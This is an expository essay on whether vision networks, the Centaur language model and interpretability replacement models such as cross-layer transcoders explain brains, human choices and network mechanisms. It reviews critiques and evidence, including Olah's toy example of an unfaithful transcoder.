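The orange and the pear are identical by correlation, because one pattern is just twice as strong as the other, but the orange is closer to the lemon by Euclidean distance.

Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that choosing between correlation and Euclidean distance as the measure of similarity amounts to a hypothesis about the mechanism. If Euclidean distance is the right measure, the later stages that tell an orange from a pear rely partly on the overall strength of activity, whereas if correlation is right, they don't rely on it. Researchers comparing brains with networks have used both measures, mostly without asking which one matters for recognising objects.

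Her main example is a 2014 study by Fernando Ramírez and colleagues of a human brain area that responds to faces. People looked at faces turned to five different angles. The researchers compared the hypothesis that each cell prefers a single view with the hypothesis that it responds alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees to the left and one turned 45 degrees to the right. Correlation favoured the single-view hypothesis, while Euclidean distance couldn't separate the two. The hypotheses come from rival theories of how people recognise faces, so the choice of measure affected whether the data favoured one theory over the other.

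Grujičić concludes that current networks don't show how the brain actually recognises objects. This seems too strong. If two measures give different results and nobody knows which is relevant, the network may still have the right mechanism. It is also easier to find out whether the strength of activity matters in the network than in the brain. Researchers can double a layer's activity and see whether the network's answers change, but they need a difficult experiment to test this in the brain.

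Grujičić goes further and denies that the networks show even how the brain could possibly recognise objects. She contrasts them with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods, which identified a cause worth investigating by showing that segregation can arise merely because people prefer not to be in a minority. She thinks that networks don't narrow the possibilities in this way, because their designers choose many features for engineering reasons and because the same network fits contradictory accounts of how populations of cells code objects. But a network without feedback that recognises objects in photographs does show that fast recognition may not need feedback, and Cao and Yamins use it to make this point. Grujičić's complaint is stronger if we restrict it to the code that the cells use.

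She proposes a sensible way to choose between measures of internal similarity. Researchers could record several networks' errors on unusual images, such as silhouettes, and see which measure best predicts similar errors. This would test whether a measure tracks something that matters for the task, but only intervening on the cells could show that they use what it tracks.

### The same score for different features

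Even with the right measure, two systems can have matching tables while tracking different features, if those features tend to occur together. For example, a brain might register only whether something has legs or wheels, and a network only whether it is furry or metallic. If we show both systems a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, each will represent the two animals as alike, the two vehicles as alike, and each animal as different from each vehicle. Their tables will be identical, with a correlation of 1.

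If we add a metal statue of a dog to the images, the brain groups it with the animals and the network groups it with the vehicles. Counting matching patterns as 0 and different ones as 1, the correlation between the tables falls to 0.17. Neither system has changed, so the original score depended on a coincidence among the images.

Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues call this a mimic effect, and Grujičić thinks something similar happens with real networks. People rely on shape to recognise objects, but Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that certain networks often rely on texture. Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that networks of these types all matched human IT about equally well. Linear maps have the same weakness, because if texture and shape vary together in the test images, a unit that responds to texture can predict a neuron that responds to shape.

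Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, criticize the claim that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. Researchers often make this claim because deep networks classify photographs most accurately and best predict people's errors and brain activity. But the standard datasets don't test which features produce the good predictions. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis, and they say that networks account for almost no findings of this kind in psychology.

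Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) connects their criticism with the general principle that data that agree with a claim support it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. Unlike the statue, the four ordinary objects couldn't have shown that the network ignores legs. By this standard, a high score on any number of ordinary photographs is weak evidence about which features the network uses.

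*Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply by Bowers and colleagues to commentaries on their article, lists findings that a model of human vision should explain. Some people with brain damage cannot see moving objects but can recognise stationary ones. Others can barely identify objects but can reach for them and handle them normally. A network that only names photographs does not explain either group's symptoms. Defenders of such networks can answer that they set out to explain fast recognition in healthy viewers. One finding on the list supports their case, because people identify an object in about 150 milliseconds, which Bowers and colleagues consider too quick for feedback to play a part.

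Other evidence in the reply concerns recognition itself. People are sensitive to how the parts of an object are arranged, but Malhotra and colleagues found that current networks fail to represent objects by their parts and the relations between them, even when explicitly trained to. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam reported in their commentary that with better brain data, the orderly match between network layers and visual areas disappeared for familiar objects, and the scores fell dramatically for unfamiliar ones. Cao and Yamins rely on that match, so its absence damages their case more than a network's failure to reproduce a phenomenon would.

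Several commentators answer that these are faults of particular networks. Felix Wichmann and colleagues see no evidence that new designs and training data couldn't overcome at least some of them, and they mention a network trained on four billion images that matches human behaviour much better. Others recommend using images closer to what people see in everyday life, or training networks to act as well as to name what they see. Bowers and colleagues agree that this work is worth doing and deny ever proposing to give up on networks, but they object to assuming that the work will succeed.

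Further progress at the task may not help. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), another of the commentaries, reports that networks rely more on nonhuman strategies as they become larger and more accurate. Cao and Yamins's argument depends on a link between doing the task well and doing it as the brain does. If the link holds only up to a certain level of accuracy, the ability to run is still a useful filter, but beyond that level a higher score is no reason to expect a better explanation.

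The commentators' other main reply is that a model of vision should at least be able to process images. Michael Spratling calls this a minimum requirement, and Bradley Love and Robert Mok dismiss the alternatives as toy models for toy problems. This is close to Cao and Yamins's condition that a model must run. Bowers and colleagues defend simpler models, including JIM, which recognises line drawings by breaking objects into solids. JIM can't process photographs, but it captures people's sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

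Both sides have a point, because they want to explain different things. JIM does not explain how a brain gets from a photograph to a name. But a network that ignores how an object's parts are arranged cannot explain why rearranging them makes it look like a different object, even if the network can name everything in the photograph. Cao and Yamins allow the right level of abstraction to depend on the capacity under study, so they could accept JIM for a narrower task, provided it also passed their test for mapping.

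### Tests in which researchers know the answer

Nobody knows the right model of the brain, so we can't check whether a score picks it out. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used a known network in place of the brain and checked whether the usual scores would identify its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections.

They first compared networks with real recordings from monkeys, using a public benchmark called Brain-Score. Very different architectures got almost the same scores, with standard deviations of 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. For V1, however, networks with a first stage designed to imitate V1 did significantly better. The similar scores could mean that all these architectures are equally good models of the later areas, or that the method isn't sensitive enough to show how they differ.

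Han and colleagues compared six networks, including convolutional ones, one with feedback loops and a transformer. They treated each in turn as the brain, recorded from 3,000 of its units per layer, and tested which of the six best predicted its responses to 3,200 images. For most targets, the candidate with the correct architecture was a separately trained copy. This was a much easier test than one on an animal's brain, because there was no noise and one candidate always had the correct architecture.

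With linear maps, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a different one scored higher for several layers in three of the six networks. When the target was ResNet18, which has no feedback loops, the scores for some layers favoured CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the target contained feedback. Han and colleagues point out that researchers have made this kind of inference about real brains, arguing for feedback partly because networks with feedback predict neurons' responses better.

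A different score, closely related to representational similarity analysis, identified the right network every time, though some wrong networks scored nearly as high. Photographs and images of objects distinguished the architectures better than textures and noise did, even in early layers, although Brain-Score uses textures and noise to test V1 and V2.

In practice, no candidate will have exactly the brain's architecture, so Han and colleagues also removed the correct network and tried the easier task of identifying only the target's family. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. A unit in an early convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the image, whereas a transformer uses an operation called attention to let distant patches affect one another from the start. The scores of the two families overlapped heavily. With linear maps, three layers of one convolutional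 target and six of another showed no significant difference between the families.

Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicts the monkey brain about as well as it predicts another copy of AlexNet. The comparison is loose because the two targets differ in many ways, but if AlexNet scores no higher when predicting a copy of itself, a better model of the brain would be hard to recognise by its score.

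A network can be wrong about low-level details such as convolution and attention and still be right about the stages of recognition, which is enough for questions about the stages. But these details matter if we want to know whether activity in one part of V1 affects cells that respond to a distant part of the scene, because convolutional and attention-based networks imply different answers. This is a difference in organisation, and good overall scores can conceal it.

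Han and colleagues recommend stimuli designed to expose such differences. For example, an experimenter could change one side of an image and see whether this affects cells that respond to the other side. They also think researchers may have to check a model's architecture against anatomy, with little help from prediction scores.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that would control populations of neurons. Like any change to an image, this was an intervention on the input. To test what the neurons contribute, researchers would have to silence or stimulate them directly, make the matching change in the network, and compare the effects on recognition. The mapping between the neurons and the network would determine which change matches.

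Cao and Yamins's standard extends to these experiments. Silencing the same group of cells in two monkeys won't cause exactly the same errors, so a network shouldn't have to match a monkey exactly. But if the network's errors differed from a monkey's no more than another monkey's did, the network would have matched both how the cells respond and what they do.

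## Language models as models of human thought

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Unlike the vision networks, it learned from the same kind of data it is meant to account for. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Its success therefore raises the question of whether a system built to predict text can explain the choices it predicts.

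Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They wrote out 160 experiments as transcripts in ordinary language. In one, a person choosing between slot machines B and C presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added 0.15% more. They adjusted only the new ones, so that the model gave higher probabilities to the keys people had pressed, and did not specify how people remember or learn.

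### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues measured misfit by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. A model that always gives that choice a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives two options equal probability scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments not in the training data.

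| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the choices new participants made, compared with 57% for the specialised models, and it beat these models in all but one experiment. The second row concerns the two-step task, in which a participant picks one of two spaceships, which takes her to one of two planets, where she asks one of two aliens for treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 has experiments with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Binz and colleagues deliberately left out all studies of logical reasoning.

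The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately and test it on that person's remaining choices. Here, the cognitive models and Centaur both had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, but Centaur could adjust to each person by reading their earlier choices in the transcript. Part of its lead may therefore come from picking up individual habits rather than from a better account of how people in general decide.

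### Predicting one choice and producing a hundred

Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, but after 50 choices the payout rates swap. She notices five choices later, so she picks the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if we let it play by itself, it picks the same machine forever, so it never reproduces her switch, which is what the experiment is about.

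Namazova and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices, and they tested Centaur on both. In the task with the swap, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. But the choices it predicted came from a simple learning model, so this result is weak evidence of how well Centaur fits people.

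Their second test used human data. In the horizon task, participants make four forced choices between two machines and then either one or six free ones. People with six free choices try the machine that looks worse more often, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur's own choices did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors on it than people do.

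Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task, and judged it much more favourably. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar tendency to explore the machine it knew less about. The two findings are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because a player can match people's average score and overall amount of exploration without exploring more when more choices remain. The horizon task is designed to measure that difference.

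Binz and colleagues report two further results that a crude imitator would probably not have produced. In the two-step task, some people simply repeat choices that were rewarded, others plan using what they know about where each spaceship goes, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs showed the same variety. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of an artificial player's, even though the player had matched statistics. Human participants had also found people easier to predict.

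### Taking away the task

If Centaur predicts choices by working through the task as a participant would, it should do badly when the task is missing. Ding and Liu (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. They removed the instructions in one condition and kept only the sequence of keys in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J.

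Centaur did worse in all three conditions than with the original text. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or was told to output J, and on two tasks when it was given only the sequence of keys. Ding and Liu conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The order to output J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript still contained the choices of a real person who had never seen the order and had pressed other keys as well. Centaur is meant to predict that person's next key, and anyone who saw a participant ignore an instruction fifty times would expect her to ignore it again. The condition with only the keys is harder to dismiss. People in a gambling task choose partly because of what they have won, and here Centaur had no record of the winnings. It could still use the fact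 that people who keep pressing a key have probably been winning with it, but its prediction would then depend on an effect of the reward rather than on the reward itself, which influences the person's choice.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by Xie and Zhu reports the complementary result that Centaur outperformed cognitive models when given no psychological task, and underperformed on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. Neither study shows that Centaur ignores the task, since intact instructions improved its predictions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that results on four tasks don't refute the broader programme but are enough to shift the burden of proof.

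### Seven digits and 256

Psych-101 includes experiments on digit span, the number of digits a person can hear or see and then repeat in order. Most people manage about seven. Jeffrey Bowers, whose criticism of vision networks appeared earlier, worked with a different team to test Centaur on longer lists. In a comment published by Error Statistics, he reports that it can often recall 256 digits correctly. It also responded accurately with a reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for.

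The first result is unsurprising given how a language model works. The digits stay in Centaur's input, and it can consult any part of that input when it produces the next digit, so it doesn't have to hold them in a memory store that could overflow. The accompanying paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that the model lacks the most basic mechanistic constraints of human cognition and that it is unclear what we would learn even if it behaved like a person under such manipulations.

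*Nature* declined to publish this criticism. According to Bowers, the editor wrote that Centaur's authors had acknowledged that it "is not a theory" and that nobody should expect it to replicate human behaviour in extreme situations. This second-hand remark is the closest thing to a reply from the authors. It is consistent with their paper, which leaves the step from Centaur to a unified theory for future research. It is also consistent with their revisions. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that the preprint claimed the first true unified model of human cognition, whereas the published version makes no such strong claim.

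Bowers answers that expecting a limit on short-term memory is not extreme, and he seems to be right, because the limit is one of the main things a theory of memory has to explain. Another journal objected that more training data might change the result. It might, but Centaur would then have learned to make mistakes on long lists while all the digits remained in its input. Suppose people's memory is a store with seven places, and we give them a second task that occupies three. A model with such a store predicts that they will remember about four digits. We would have no reason to expect the same prediction from the retrained Centaur unless its training data happened to include that result.

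Orr and colleagues add that Centaur and the participants never did the same experiment. People in a go/no-go task see signals on a screen and respond quickly or hold back, whereas Centaur reads a text description. Nobody had yet given people the text version to see whether they behave the same way. Even a perfect account of how Centaur uses the text to choose a key would therefore leave out part of what the people did.

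### From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, examine how researchers reason from a model's performance to claims about the mind. If a model shares the mind's mechanism, it should behave as people do. When a model does behave that way, researchers infer that it shares the mechanism. This doesn't follow, as $M$ and $M^*$ show. Guest told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2025) that prediction was "a red herring" in Centaur's case because its makers had not used a theory of cognition to build it.

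Defenders of Centaur can accept the logical point and say that they never meant to offer a proof. One match could be luck, but a hundred and sixty matches in tests of memory, gambling and learning would be a strange coincidence if nothing inside the two systems were alike. Scientists argue like this all the time, and we can use Bayes's rule to see when it works. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the model shares the mechanism and $E$ the evidence that it matches people:

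$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose we start out 99% sure that a model's mechanism differs from people's. Suppose also that a model with the right mechanism would match people in 90% of experiments, and one with the wrong mechanism in 30%. Each match triples the odds of a shared mechanism. Ten independent matches multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to about 600 to 1 in favour. So enough varied matches can make a shared mechanism probable, and Guest and Martin's argument does not rule this out.

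The reply fails for Centaur's main results because of the last term. Centaur's makers trained it to produce the matches. If a flexible model with the wrong mechanism would also match people in 90% of experiments after such training, each match leaves the odds unchanged, and after 160 matches we are still 99% sure that the mechanisms differ. The variety of the experiments doesn't help, because the same training explains all the matches.

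Orr and colleagues give a reason to think that a model with the wrong mechanism would still predict behavior well. They compare Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two programs that specify how memory, learning and decision work together in a mind. No serious theory of this kind allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or memories of events to become easier to recall over time. If people did behave this way, that would be evidence against the theories. Centaur could learn the same behavior from the data, so its success in predicting how people actually behave is weaker evidence about how their minds work.

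The tests on new experiments count for more, since training did not guarantee success in them, and they count for most where the experiments differed most from the training data. Changing spaceships to carpets leaves the task almost the same, and Llama had been trained on a great deal of text about slot machines and logic before fine-tuning. A severe test is one that a model with the wrong mechanism would probably fail. Bowers complains that all 160 of the main comparisons tested predictions of withheld data, and that none changed anything to test a hypothesis. He thinks journals are partly responsible, since they prefer similarities to differences, although he mentions a recent competition that invited researchers to devise tests that make models fail.

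The digit experiment was a test of this kind. If Centaur shared human short-term memory, it would have almost no chance of recalling 256 digits, so this one mismatch outweighs any number of easy matches. But the result bears only on memory. Centaur could still weigh gains and losses roughly as people do, and researchers would have to test that separately.

### The match with brain activity

Centaur's makers also tried to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people doing the two-step task from the model's internal activity at the same point in the transcript. Centaur's activity predicted the brain scans better than Llama's did, although Centaur was fine-tuned only on behaviour. The variables of a standard cognitive model did much worse. In a second set of scans, from five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007, which was not statistically significant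 for any single layer.

Like the similarity scores for vision, good predictions of this kind show which information the two systems share. A person doing the two-step task has to register which planet she has reached and whether she found treasure, and a transcript of the task contains the same facts. A network that represents these facts in thousands of numbers gives a regression more predictors than a cognitive model that has only a few. Neither analysis changed Centaur's internal activity to test whether its choices would change as a person's would after a matching change in the brain.

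More recent evidence makes Centaur's match with people look less special. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without such training also aligned closely with the brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people.

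Their results show only that these scores can't single out Centaur, not that all the models lack the human mechanism, since several models could share it. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore use a grid to judge systems by how far their structure follows what we know of human cognition, how general they are, and how well they match human performance. They don't ask for a complete structural match, which only another human being could provide. Anyone using the grid must still decide at which level of description the structures have to agree, as with the correspondence requirement.

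### Networks small enough to read

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to Centaur, which Li and Mattar also worked on. Its recurrent networks have one to four units, whose state carries over from one trial to the next. Mattar reports that these networks predicted individual choices better than dozens of classical models across six tasks in which animals or people learn from rewards, and that two to four units were often enough for the best predictions.

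Because the networks had so few variables, the researchers could plot how a network's state changed after each event and infer its strategy from the plot. Suppose a network's single variable $d$ measures how strongly it prefers the left of two levers. After each event, such as an unrewarded press on the left, they plot the new value of $d$ against the old one. A straight line means that the learner always corrects its preference by the same proportion. A line that flattens at high values means that one unrewarded press reduces any strong preference to about the same level.

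The number of variables can itself be informative. Imagine a brain that stores a value for each lever, $v_L$ and $v_R$, and bases its choice only on the difference, $d = v_L - v_R$. After a press on the left with reward $r$, the value of the left lever moves halfway towards $r$. If the value of the other lever also fades by half, then

$$d_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2} d + \tfrac{1}{2} r$$

We need only $d$ to predict what happens next, so the network with one variable is a coarser description of this brain that leaves out nothing relevant to its choices. If the other lever's value does not change after a press, one variable is not enough. For example, the values 0.8 and 0.6 give the same difference as 0.4 and 0.2. After an unrewarded press on the left, the first pair becomes 0.4 and 0.6, which favours the right lever, and the second becomes 0.2 and 0.2, which favours neither. A network with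 two units should then predict better than a network with one.

Guest and Martin's argument applies here too. A brain might keep a list of recent rewards and add them up afresh before each choice, giving less weight to older ones. With suitable weights, it would make exactly the same choices as a brain that keeps a running preference. But if an experimenter briefly disturbed the preference, the brain with the running preference would carry the disturbance into later choices, while the brain with the list would recover at once because its list was intact. We can't tell from the tiny network which kind of brain we have, but we can use it to work out what to disturb and what to look for. No one has yet identified a variable in Centaur as the preference, so we can't use Centaur to design this experiment.

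Small networks achieve this clarity by covering only one simple task at a time. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) uses short computer programs for the same purpose. A language model writes the programs, and researchers can read the ones that fit the observed choices as hypotheses about how people and animals learn.

### How much a theory has yet to capture

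A model that shares none of the mind's mechanism can still show that a theory of the mind is incomplete. On the two-step task with magic carpets, guessing scores 0.69, the standard cognitive model 0.61 and Centaur 0.51 (lower is better). The cognitive model improves on guessing by 0.08 and Centaur by 0.18. People's choices therefore contain at least twice as much regularity as the standard theory captures, regardless of how Centaur predicts them. The true amount may be larger, since a better predictor could exist.

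Some of this regularity may matter little to the theory. If people tend to alternate between keys out of boredom, Centaur can use the habit to predict their choices, but a theory of planning need not mention it. Xie and Zhu's findings suggest that such dependencies between successive choices account for much of Centaur's advantage. So a theorist has to look at the individual choices that Centaur predicts and her own model misses.

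Binz and colleagues did this for an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. A formal version of this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Centaur fitted them better still, with a misfit of 72.5 compared with the rule's 181.7, on a measure that also penalises complexity.

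The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. In one of them, the first and fourth experts liked product A, and everyone except the first expert liked product B. The rule predicts B, by three ratings to two, but the participant chose A. In all the other missed choices, people had also sided with a better expert against the majority. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which reduced the misfit to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

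The new model has a variable for the number of positive ratings, another for the best expert's opinion, and a weight for each. The list of failures that led to this model came from Centaur, but any explanation the model provides doesn't depend on how Centaur works. The model still has to be tested. If people combine the two considerations, telling them that the best expert has become unreliable should reduce the weight they give that expert's opinion and leave the effect of the majority unchanged.

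## Replacement models that reach a network's answers by other steps

Centaur is a network that imitates people, and researchers can also train a simpler model to imitate a network that is too complicated to read. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan, and a researcher finds a short series of yes-or-no questions that reproduces 95% of the network's decisions on 10,000 applicants. This series is a surrogate model, and the bank might offer it to customers as an explanation of the network's decisions.

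In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to this practice. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary. The bank's surrogate is wrong about 500 applicants, and it doesn't show which ones. Rudin recommends building readable models instead. That is good advice for the bank if the questions work about as well as the network, but nobody has a readable program that can do what a language model does.

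Rudin's objection concerns outputs, but a surrogate can match a network's outputs and still reach them by different steps. If most people in one district have low incomes, the surrogate's questions might be about the district while the network uses income, and the two would still agree on nearly everyone. Researchers who study language models therefore use replacement models that copy a network's internal activity as well as its answers.

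### Replacing the layers of a language model

The transformers behind most language models process text in layers. Each layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at each word. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers take as input. The units of an MLP are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

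A transcoder is a replacement for one MLP. It has many more units than the MLP, called features, but only a few are active at once. If $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ its output, the transcoder computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x), \quad \hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\, a$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ is the pattern that activates one feature, $\sigma$ sets activity below a threshold to 0, and each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what one feature adds to the output. Training reduces a penalty for feature activity plus the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. The penalty keeps most features inactive, so researchers can try to label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

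Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. A feature in their transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{out}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

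Here $a^k$ is the activity of the features that read their input at layer $k$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output at every layer at once.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word). When they substituted it for all the MLPs, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. They made the test harder by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the figure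 comes from a fairly small model and short passages, and may not hold for larger models or other kinds of text.

### Tracing an answer and testing the trace

A model that matches the original network half the time is unreliable for studying any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each text they study. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original network, and at each layer they add back whatever the transcoder missed. For example, if the original MLP gives 10 and the transcoder gives 8, they add 2. The adjusted model then produces exactly the original's output on that text.

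They point out that this exact match doesn't show that the two models work the same way. Suppose a change to the text raises the original MLP's output from 10 to 20 but the transcoder's only from 8 to 9. The adjusted model, which adds a fixed correction of 2, would then give 11 instead of 20.

In the adjusted model, each active feature affects later ones by multiplication and addition. If a feature's activity is 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. Ameisen and colleagues draw each contribution as an arrow in what they call an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short text, so they keep only the most influential ones and group features with similar roles by hand.

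One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features represent the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for a total of about 92. A separate path starts from the final digits, 6 and 9, and leads to features for totals ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

The researchers test such graphs on the original network. They change a feature's activity, calculate how this would change the feature's output, and add the difference to the original network's MLP outputs. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the path for final digits broke down, the path for rough size stayed mostly intact, and the network output 98. Adding 9 to 9 would account for the final 8, but the same logic predicts 92 when the features for the final 9 are reversed, and the network output 91. The graph correctly showed which path each digit belongs to, but the researchers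 couldn't work out the new answers from it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species. Findings about the stand-in apply to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and matching outputs can't establish that. Intervening on the original network gives better evidence, because the effects occur in the network being explained.

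Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first. When they made the same change in the adjusted model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer after that. Their case studies are less demanding tests, because in those they usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

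The graphs also leave out everything that attention determines. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but not to anything that explained how the network identified that option as correct.

### A shortcut for absolute values

A model is mechanistically faithful to its target if it reaches the target's outputs by the same steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a very small example of a transcoder that is not mechanistically faithful. Olah presents the work as an informal note, with low confidence in its claims, but the example is simple enough to check.

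The target takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each position $i$ in the list:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For $-0.4$, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Most numbers in the training lists are 0, and the rest are random values between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learns units almost identical to the target's.

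Olah then made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. The feature is active when the input is $p$, and it writes $p$, which is the right answer because $p$ contains no negative numbers. The target has no unit of this kind and treats $p$ like any other list.

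Training produces this feature because it penalizes activity. A faithful transcoder needs three active features on $p$, one for each 1, whereas the shortcut needs only one. But the ordinary features must then be inactive on $p$, or the answer would be too large. In Olah's experiment, training changed their input weights to make them inactive on $p$.

We can reproduce the effect with weights chosen for illustration, using only the first three positions and numbers from 0 to 1. The ordinary feature for the first position is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, and those for the other two follow the same pattern. The shortcut is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which adds its value to all three outputs.

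| Input | Target's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.24, 0.24, 0 |

The transcoder is right on $p$ and whenever at most one of the three numbers is nonzero. If each number in an ordinary list has a 2% chance of being nonzero, only about one ordinary list in 850 has two or more nonzero numbers in the first three positions. One list in 20 is the repeated list. Training therefore produces a transcoder that makes rare errors in exchange for a frequent saving, and its outputs still match the network's on almost all the data.

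A feature like this would be faithful if the target had memorised $p$ too. Language models probably memorise some passages that occur often in their training data, so a researcher who finds such a feature in a transcoder can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the target has also memorised the passage. According to Olah, the shortcut needs both a repeated example and a penalty for activity, and the product of the two determines whether it appears.

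In the third row of the table, lowering the first number changes only the first output in the target, but all three in the transcoder. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output changes when we change each input slightly. For the first three positions at $p$, the target's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the illustrative transcoder's is all 1s. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, training no longer produced the shortcut, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

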